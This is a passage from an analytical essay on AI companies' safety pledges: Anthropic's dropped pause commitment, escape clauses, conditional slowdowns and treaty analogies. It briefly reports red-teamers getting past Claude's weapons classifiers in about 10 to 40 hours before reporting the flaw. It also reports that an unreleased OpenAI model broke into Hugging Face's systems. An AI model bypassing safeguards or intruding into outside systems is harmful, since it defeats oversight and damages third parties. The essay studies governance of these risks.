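Critics reply that Anthropic helped create the lack of political will it cited for giving up its pledge. Mowshowitz quotes I.M.J. McInnis, who argued that political will is partly the responsibility of the leading developers, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years telling the public that a pause was not worth considering. No one knows how much difference a more alarmed Anthropic would have made, but if McInnis is right, the company can't blame the lack of political will entirely on bad luck.

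Finally, the pledge assumed that Anthropic could reach the required security in time. People generally understood ASL-4 and above to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers. By early 2026 the company's leaders thought they might well have models that needed such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the company slowed almost as much. He and Anthropic both cite a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

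This failure was the easiest to foresee. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he repeatedly told people that such security was unachievable, and that Anthropic staff dismissed him. Karnofsky writes that he also thought it unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but supported the goal because he reasoned that companies could start working towards it and "figure something out" later. Anthropic says it knew it probably could not meet the later requirements without governments. So the company was relying on its forecast about politics and had no separate plan for meeting them alone.

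The pledge would have worked as intended only if all three expectations had been right. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance of all three being right would be 34 per cent. The real odds were probably better, because a clear danger line would have made it easier to persuade governments, and governments could have helped with security. But these links also meant that if one expectation failed, the others were more likely to fail.

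An ambiguous risk isn't obviously a reason to drop a pledge. A critic who writes as aysja argued that if nobody can measure the danger, no company can know that it is acting safely. Anthropic responded by promising less, even though by this argument the situation had become worse than the one it had planned for.

Karnofsky and his critics stress different terms in the simple test for a pledge, *p* > *L*/(*L* + *tB*). Karnofsky worries mainly about a low *p* (the chance that the forecast is right) and a high *L* (the loss if it is wrong). His critics think *t* is high, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to carry on, and that *B* is enormous, because a pause might avert a catastrophe. With *L* at 30 and *t* at 0.5, raising *B* from 10 to 100 lowers the required *p* from 0.857 to 0.375. Karnofsky answers that a lone pause would avert little if rivals carried on, so its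 *B* is much smaller than that of a pause by everyone.

### A reason not to declare danger

The pledge also affected how the company judged its own models. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky writes that this could have been extremely damaging to the company while doing the public little good. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it.

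An example with invented numbers illustrates this pressure. Suppose a company loses 120 if it denies having crossed a threshold and later turns out to have crossed it. If declaring the crossing triggers a pause that loses the company 100, it gains by declaring only when it is more than 83 per cent sure (100/120). If declaring triggers only an outside review that loses it 6, it gains when it is more than 5 per cent sure (6/120). The harsher the consequence of declaring, the more evidence a company will want before it admits a danger, and evidence that strong is rare in the grey zone around a threshold.

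Salami tactics depend on the same reluctance, but here the company would be both the side testing the limit and the side responsible for enforcing it. It chooses the tests, interprets the results and would lose money by pausing.

Anthropic's solution was to remove the consequence, and Karnofsky expects this to make its Risk Reports more honest. But it also removes much of the protection. As aysja pointed out, the company may now admit more readily that a model is dangerous, and then release it. A company that hasn't promised to pause can also still be tempted to play down a risk because of its customers, investors or regulators.

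### What the pledge achieved

The best-documented success concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of resistance to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Engineers had to run the classifiers efficiently inside the product, other staff had to deal with customers when the classifiers blocked harmless questions, and outside platforms offering Claude had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate.

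People disagree about how much protection this gives. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Habryka estimated that anyone could get past any model's defences with about ten hours' work. The demonstration he cited involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. The people who carried it out said they later got past the biological safeguards too, in roughly 40 hours, and reported the weakness so that it could be fixed. Forty hours is not much for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

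The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Writing things down also helped. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have proposed weakening a safeguard, someone has often said that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Other companies were also paying attention, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

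Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, but security against the best state hackers was so far out of reach that staff either considered desperate long shots or made gradual improvements and hoped the requirement would not apply soon. His conclusion fits the study John cites, in which data-entry workers set themselves cautious targets and nearly always met them.

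It is less clear how much of the success came from the threat of a pause. Karnofsky gives most of the credit to a goal that everyone in the company knew about and the friction facing anyone who got in its way. The new Roadmap relies on that being true, because missing one of its goals will bring embarrassment and poor performance reviews but won't stop a training run. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals, but these were to launch some research projects and finish an internal report, so they don't test whether embarrassment is enough when a safeguard is expensive.

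### Did the pledge ever bind?

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them in advance. In the best-known example, an early exchange with Hubinger, someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. He also thought there was a substantial chance the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

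Hubinger says people have misread his reply. He was answering a claim that the policy did not state its conditions, and it did state them. Whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. He adds that he had always said such policies would work only if they led to regulation, and he now thinks people should expect less of them.

Habryka answers that the critic had asked when the company would *actually* pause. He compares Hubinger's defence to that of a website operator who tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then a week later uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the policy and share them. Hubinger's account is fair to the literal wording of his reply, but that reply would have given the wrong answer to a reader who wanted to know what Anthropic would do under pressure.

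Drake Thomas, another Anthropic researcher, concedes more. He thinks Habryka picked a poor example, but he agrees that much of the policy's first version, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he notes that the policy always allowed for revision and had said the company might loosen its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

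Habryka's deeper objection is that a pledge isn't a commitment if its maker can rewrite it. The buyer in Schelling's story makhis $5,000 bet with a third person, and can't get out of it unless that person agrees. But Anthropic's board could change the company's policy, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

Karnofsky replies that "revise anytime" poorly describes what happened. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. Mowshowitz says revision also meets resistance because people get angry when a company breaks its word. That anger was the pledge's only outside enforcement, and he objects to Karnofsky's treating it as one more reason to stop making such pledges.

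Karnofsky's own account of the pressure inside Anthropic shows that the pledge was partly binding. People were afraid to say honestly that a threshold had been crossed, which they would not have been if everyone had regarded the policy as freely revisable. But when the company faced the prospect of a pause that might last years, it changed the policy instead. A partly binding pledge can distort a company's judgement for years without producing the pause that was meant to justify it.

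Other people had made plans around the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, since the company had hoped that a working example would make such rules more likely. Habryka says that when he warned that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, people told him this couldn't be right because Anthropic had committed to preventing it.

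Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in such claims but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Asking for specifics is reasonable, and public evidence of individual decisions is thin. But the request doesn't answer Habryka's example, in which people relied on the pledge as a prediction about the world. The pledge could mislead them even if they had never dealt with Anthropic.

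The two sides quarrel about blame but agree on a good deal else. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious design if he had known that people would treat it as unchangeable. Mowshowitz thinks it is better for the company to admit that it won't keep a commitment than to break it quietly later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

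They differ over what to believe next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that as far as he could recall, every company that had promised to do something safe and expensive later had broken its promise when the time came. Mowshowitz now treats Anthropic's statements about the future as intentions, and trusts a stand a company takes today more than one it promises to take later. He also said that if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about it.

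### The delay of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Version 3.4 has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at double the normal rate, as long as AI's contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason and seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If growth in computing power and better algorithms would normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

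METR has since found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers believed much of the increase came from AI's help. The threshold is broader than this estimate because it concerns AI abilities as a whole and compares the pace with the fastest Anthropic has seen over a long period without much help from AI.

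Karnofsky says that under the old policy, crossing the highest threshold for AI research would have required a pause or a slowdown. Version 3.4 instead mainly calls for outside review of the company's Risk Report. Anthropic therefore has less reason to delay declaring that it has crossed the threshold, but it can also continue past a point it once associated with stopping.

On 30 November Anthropic did slow down somewhat. According to ABC News, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how well they act on human values and intentions, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already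 moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would start at 14 days and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than its predecessors. The purpose is to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check the results.

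No pledge seems to have forced any of this. Version 3.4 still contains promises to delay in certain situations, but they depend on where competitors stand, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". A company that keeps its discretion can therefore still choose to slow down, and people who took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would never hold back were too pessimistic. Discretion also let Anthropic choose a manageable delay. The old policy might have required a halt until the company's security could withstand state hackers, and Anthropic would probably have rewritten the policy before accepting that.

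Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay by itself will push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run is on hold. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid acceleration, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

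Amodei was also under outside pressure when he made the decision. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November. In the same month, the Center for AI Safety had organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Anthropic may have acted out of concern about the risks, its reputation, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell, and no published standard requires a delay, so they have nothing to compare the decision with.

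The delay does not show whether the company would slow down whenever the danger was great enough or only when it had little to lose by doing so. Amodei called the delay a substantial concession, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the share price rose by almost 16 per cent that day, and six weeks falls well short of the extended, costly pause that Mowshowitz had in mind. Amodei also writes that if the company came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That is a statement of intent about a much harder decision, which would be made by the people who stand to lose most by stopping.

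Amodei hopes to formalise the company's new steps over time. A 14-day trial is a low-stakes way to find out how a waiting period works before anyone depends on it, and Anthropic could bind itself later with better information than it had in 2023. But waiting to commit helps only if Anthropic gets that information before it is tempted to skip a delay. January will be an early test. If the safeguards are still not good enough and a rival has released a stronger model, a further delay would set Anthropic back much more than the first one did.

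## Escape clauses and conditional pledges

Anthropic found its first pause pledge too demanding to keep, and its current policy leaves most decisions to the company's judgement. Governments have long used several arrangements between those two in treaties and central banking.

An escape clause states when and how the maker of a pledge may stop keeping it. A conditional pledge applies only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. The two can sound alike, but they differ in whether the pledge binds from the start. A company that says "We will keep this safeguard unless a rival drops its own" must keep the safeguard until a rival drops one, while a company that says "We will adopt this safeguard if all our rivals do" has no obligation until they have all adopted it.

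A pledge can also have an expiry date, after which it lapses unless its maker renews it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's yield target would have expired in April 2023 if the bank had kept it on the bond that matured that month. A scheduled review is weaker, because the pledge continues unless somebody changes it. The maker can also keep the right to leave but make leaving harder, for example by requiring a fine, a public explanation or a long notice period.

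### What an exit is worth

The earlier test for a rigid pledge used a gain of 10 if the forecast behind it is right, a loss of 30 if the forecast is wrong, and a 50% chance that, without a pledge, temptation would prevent the right act. With those figures, the pledge passed only if the probability *p* that the forecast is right exceeded 0.857.

Now suppose the pledge's maker can exit at a loss of 5 and does so only when the forecast is wrong. His loss from a wrong forecast then falls from 30 to 5, so *p* only has to exceed 5/(5 + 0.5 × 10), or 0.5.

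But a person who wants to leave has a motive to decide that the clause applies. Suppose he misuses the exit in 30 per cent of the cases where the forecast is right, each time losing 5 and giving up the gain of 10. When the forecast is right, the pledge is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5 on average, only 0.5 more than he would get with no pledge. That advantage has to make up for the 5 he loses whenever the forecast is wrong, so the pledge is worth making only if *p* exceeds 5/5.5, or about 0.909, which is a higher threshold than the rigid pledge had.

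| Average value when | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He makes no pledge | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| The pledge is rigid | −6 | 2 | 6 |
| He uses the exit only when the forecast is wrong | 4 | 7 | 8.5 |
| He also misuses it 30 per cent of the time | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.45 |

Even a misused exit reduces the damage from a bad forecast, so at *p* = 0.8 a pledge with an exit beats a rigid one, though he would do better still with no pledge. If the exit costs *c* and he misuses it with probability *m*, a pledge with an exit beats no pledge only when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *tB* − *m*(*B* + *c*)). With these figures, once *m* is above about 28 per cent, *p* must be higher to justify a pledge with an exit than to justify a rigid one. If *m* is above a third, he is always better off with no pledge than with one that has an exit.

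The value of the clause depends on who judges whether it applies. If the maker of the pledge judges, the decision belongs to the person whose weakness was the reason for the pledge. If an outsider judges, and wrongly releases him only 5 per cent of the time, the required *p* falls to 0.54. The outsider may also hold him to a pledge that no longer makes sense. If that happens in a fifth of the cases where the forecast is wrong, his average loss across all such cases is 10 and *p* must exceed 0.70, which is still well below 0.857.

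### Charging for the exit

A penalty for leaving can partly replace the judge. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, starts from the temptation to surprise people with inflation, which Kydland and Prescott described. To guard against it, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a fixed penalty. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty. After a severe shock it would be, so the banker gives the government just enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled. Lohmann found that the best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive. Without a penalty, the appointment wouldn't bind the government at all, but policy would be too rigid when the economy most needed help if overruling were impossible.

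In the model, the power to overrule changes what the banker does even though nobody ever uses it. Australian law has long let the government overrule the Reserve Bank if it explains itself to Parliament, but no government had ever done so when reviewers examined the Bank in 2023. The power may still have influenced the Bank, but that is hard to judge when no government had used it.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) apply similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. A government that promises low tariffs can't predict which industries will later demand protection, or how forcefully. If it has no way out, it may break the whole agreement under pressure, or refuse to sign. An escape clause lets it raise a tariff temporarily, accept a penalty, and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be high enough that governments don't use the clause at every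 complaint, but low enough that they prefer it to abandoning the agreement. They conclude that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and longer-lasting.

An exit penalty can deter people from leaving for bad reasons and still let them leave for good ones only if the bad reasons are weaker. Suppose a person tempted to abandon a sound pledge would gain 12 by leaving it, and would lose 30 by staying in a mistaken one. A penalty of 5 deters him from leaving in neither case. A penalty of 15 keeps him in the sound pledge but still lets him leave the mistaken one, and the required *p* is then 0.75.

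A pause in AI development is a difficult case for this method. A company that pauses loses roughly the same customers and revenue whether or not its model is dangerous, and most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A charge big enough to stop the company from ending a justified pause may therefore also stop it from ending a mistaken one. Somebody has to examine the evidence to tell whether a pause is justified.

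### Exits in treaties

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that don't know how the gains from an agreement will be divided, but can sign for a limited period, see how it works, and renegotiate. Her main example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, but West Germany and Italy were among those unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would affect them. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide the treaty's future. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) studies a random sample of 234 agreements and finds that states tend to include this kind of flexibility where they face the uncertainty it is meant to handle.

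The right to leave doesn't seem to make treaties collapse. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted about 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from some 5,400 multilateral agreements, most of which had many members. However, governments may stay in many treaties because they promised little they hadn't already planned to do.

The nuclear treaty also shows what happens when a member can decide for itself whether it may leave. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but they can't overrule it. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to wait only the one day left in its notice period. It tested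 a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice period gave other governments time to negotiate in 1993, but no way to keep North Korea in the treaty.

In trade law, outside judges can rule on whether a government was entitled to use an escape clause. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a government impose temporary "safeguard" tariffs if a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. The tariffs can last up to four years at first and eight in all, and other members can challenge them. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel in March 2002. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against him in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and he lifted the tariffs in December. The ruling helped to end the misuse, but by then American steelmakers had had 21 months of protection. A government can also disable the appeals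 body if it dislikes it. The United States blocked new appointments, and by the end of 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases.

Governments can also raise tariffs by finding that foreign firms are "dumping" goods at unfairly low prices. The importing country's own officials make the first decision, and the country owes no compensation. From 1995 to 2020, governments opened more than 6,000 anti-dumping investigations but only about 400 safeguard investigations. These counts exaggerate the difference, because each anti-dumping case covers one exporting country while a safeguard usually covers them all. Even so, the difference fits the idea that people will use an escape clause when they can decide for themselves whether it applies.

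That easy exit may still have helped trade. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with anti-dumping laws were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs. This supports Rosendorff and Milner, although some governments may have passed the laws because they already planned to open their markets.

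### Three clauses for AI companies

When METR promoted the idea of pause pledges for AI companies, it also suggested an escape clause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) addresses the worry that cautious developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Under the clause, a developer could keep scaling up its models if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

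OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an escape clause. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels, each with its own required safeguards. If a rival develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

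Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is a set of conditional pledges. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions at least match theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that it could adopt as cheaply as a competitor did, but not necessarily to delay in the meantime.

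| | METR, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky and other remedies have failed | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures |
| Effect | The developer may continue | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must delay if its safeguards fall short |
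| Judge | The developer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Disclosure | To employees, the board and state authorities | To the public, with information to back up the comparison with the rival | No specific duty to announce that a condition applies; some analysis of competitors in Risk Reports |
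| Evidence | The developer's belief; no stated standard | Rigorous confirmation of what the rival did | "Clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors |

In all three cases the company judges its own situation, so disclosure has to provide much of the scrutiny that an outside judge would. METR's version would make using the escape clause embarrassing, since few executives would want to tell a government that their product poses an immediate danger of catastrophe. But it doesn't require them to tell the public, who might object most.

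OpenAI's duty to disclose is broader, and its trigger is easier to check because other people can examine a model that a rival has released. It is less clear how far OpenAI could then lower its safeguards. If its safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the rival's rate 2, any rating above 2 is still "more protective". The requirement not to raise the overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but the more dangerous the rival's model is, the easier it is to argue that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little risk. If several companies reasoned like this, each could lower its safeguards most of the way to the level of the least careful company.

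Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, quoting OpenAI's sentence saying it "may adjust" its requirements. In the same announcement, OpenAI listed conditions for doing so that make the clause considerably narrower than that sentence suggests.

Anthropic's pledges differ most in their effect when evidence is lacking. Suppose that clear evidence about rivals is available only 30 per cent of the time. A company that needs such evidence to leave a pledge would stay bound in at least 70 per cent of the cases where it was entitled to leave, while a company that needs it before the pledge applies would stay free in at least 70 per cent of the cases where it ought to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition holds, and says it will use its best judgement.

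Neither promise to delay would apply if Anthropic were level with one careless rival, because it would not be in the lead and its competitors would not all have strong safety measures. Safeguards are most likely to suffer in that kind of race. The requirement that *all* relevant competitors be careful is also hard to meet. If there were four of them, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41 per cent of the time.

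The pledge for a clear lead is useful because under it the company would stop when stopping is least likely to hand the lead to someone else. This resembles the strategy of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who slows down until the other firm catches up. If Anthropic goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, on the grounds that its own models add relatively little, its Risk Report must describe how its precautions compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation, and both the board and the Trust must approve.

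### Amending the pledge instead

A company that can rewrite its pledge can drop it without waiting for any specified condition to be met. When Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, it cited the danger that careful developers would stop while others raced on, but added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It amended the policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for. An escape clause that required a rival to have raced ahead would not have released the company.

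The rules for amending a pledge therefore matter as much as its escape clause. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice, whereas a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice. Version 3.4 kept this procedure.

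OpenAI faced a test of its own framework in August 2026, when it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended many Astra and cybersecurity projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

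That fell short of a complete halt, but OpenAI had only preliminary evidence. It attached no condition about rivals, so it did not use the lack of an agreement as a reason to carry on. But Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that writes rules when it already has a particular model in mind knows what each rule would require it to give up.

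### Slowing down only if others do

A long pause is harder for one company to promise than a stronger safeguard, and the main proposals of 2026 make a pause conditional on what other developers do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark considered what to do if AI systems began to design their own successors. They wrote that if developers could verify each other's conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

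This is an expectation and not quite a pledge. Favaro and Clark also say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they don't supply those terms. They stress that compliance would be hard to check. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

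The payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both companies stop, 1 each if both race, and 5 for one that races alone) show why verification matters. If each promises to stop only when the other verifiably stops, neither can openly race alone. If either refuses to join, both race and get 1 each, so joining is better. A company could still join and cheat. If it gets 5 when it escapes detection and 1 when the other catches it and resumes racing, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of detection is below one half. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would have to catch a cheat about nine times in ten to deter cheating.

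In July 2026, AI company employees petitioned the US government for the tools to do this. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls for an international effort to develop those tools. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit them or their employers to do so later. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

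Several signers gave reasons for preparing early. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that governments and companies might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, and that it was prudent to build the trust and infrastructure beforehand. His colleague Geoff Penington mentioned antitrust law, which is a practical reason to involve a government, since competitors generally can't agree among themselves to hold back a product. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the race to build advanced AI, thought the statement badly understated the danger. He also doubted that security measures would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

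One objection to conditional pledges is that the conditions may never be met, so a company can look willing to stop without ever having to. The June report gives this objection some support. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that rivals can verify such agreements, but they add that such arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". The treaty also ended in a factual dispute when the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

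The reply is that developers would make no promise at all without the condition. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed the statement, wrote that no single developer is willing to stop alone, so they have to coordinate. Conditional promises can also avoid a deadlock in which each party waits for the others to go first, if the promises all take effect together once enough parties have signed.

Experience with treaties suggests that a pledge conditional on enough others joining shouldn't require everyone to join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, haven't ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries, including developed countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of the developed world's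 carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 although the United States had refused to join. If five AI developers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing to a verified slowdown, a rule that needed all five would succeed 33 per cent of the time, while a rule that needed at least four would succeed 74 per cent of the time. If only four agreed, they would have to accept that the fifth might race ahead, as Kyoto's members accepted that the largest emitter was outside.

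The test-ban treaty also offers some support for preparing before the condition is met. Its members have already built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The network didn't bring the treaty into force, but it removed one excuse for staying out, that nobody could check compliance.

AI companies could likewise help to show that they mean their conditional promises to stop by paying for verification research, letting inspectors into their data centres and agreeing on a precise trigger. A company that expects never to have to stop has little reason to do these things. Anthropic said its research institute would work with others on the systems that a slowdown would require, hold discussions with governments and competitors, and publish the results. It can do this whether or not any rival agrees to stop.

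## When AI companies and governments should bind themselves

Escape clauses and conditions make a pledge safer to give, but they don't settle whether a company or government should give one. People usually want binding rules for AI because they distrust how companies will decide under pressure.

### Why judgement bends towards going ahead

If an AI company doesn't commit in advance to when it would hold back a model, it will make that decision after paying to train the model, with customers waiting and a rival perhaps a few weeks behind. These pressures can bias the decision even if everyone involved is honest. The evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous, so people who want to release it will find the reassuring interpretation easier to believe, and anyone who keeps raising doubts will be holding up several hundred colleagues.

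A rule to stop changes what its makers do only when they would rather continue, since otherwise they would stop anyway. So whenever the rule matters, they will have an argument against it, and having one is only weak evidence that the rule is mistaken. Suppose the rule is mistaken in 20 per cent of the cases where it applies, and its makers want to drop it in all of those cases and in 60 per cent of the cases where it is right. When they want to drop it, the chance that it is mistaken rises only from 20 to 29 per cent (0.20 out of 0.68).

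There is some evidence that AI companies face this problem. Karnofsky described pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is one newspaper's account, and in any large company some earlier warning will seem to have predicted whatever goes wrong.

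Executives seem to recognise the pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected a listing to make such decisions harder. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". But he also thinks competition can make companies safer, and he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

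Politicians are under pressure too. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the state's AI safety law before it passed. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. That gives Trump little reason to welcome evidence that an American model is too dangerous to release.

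### Elster's doubts, and rules built to change

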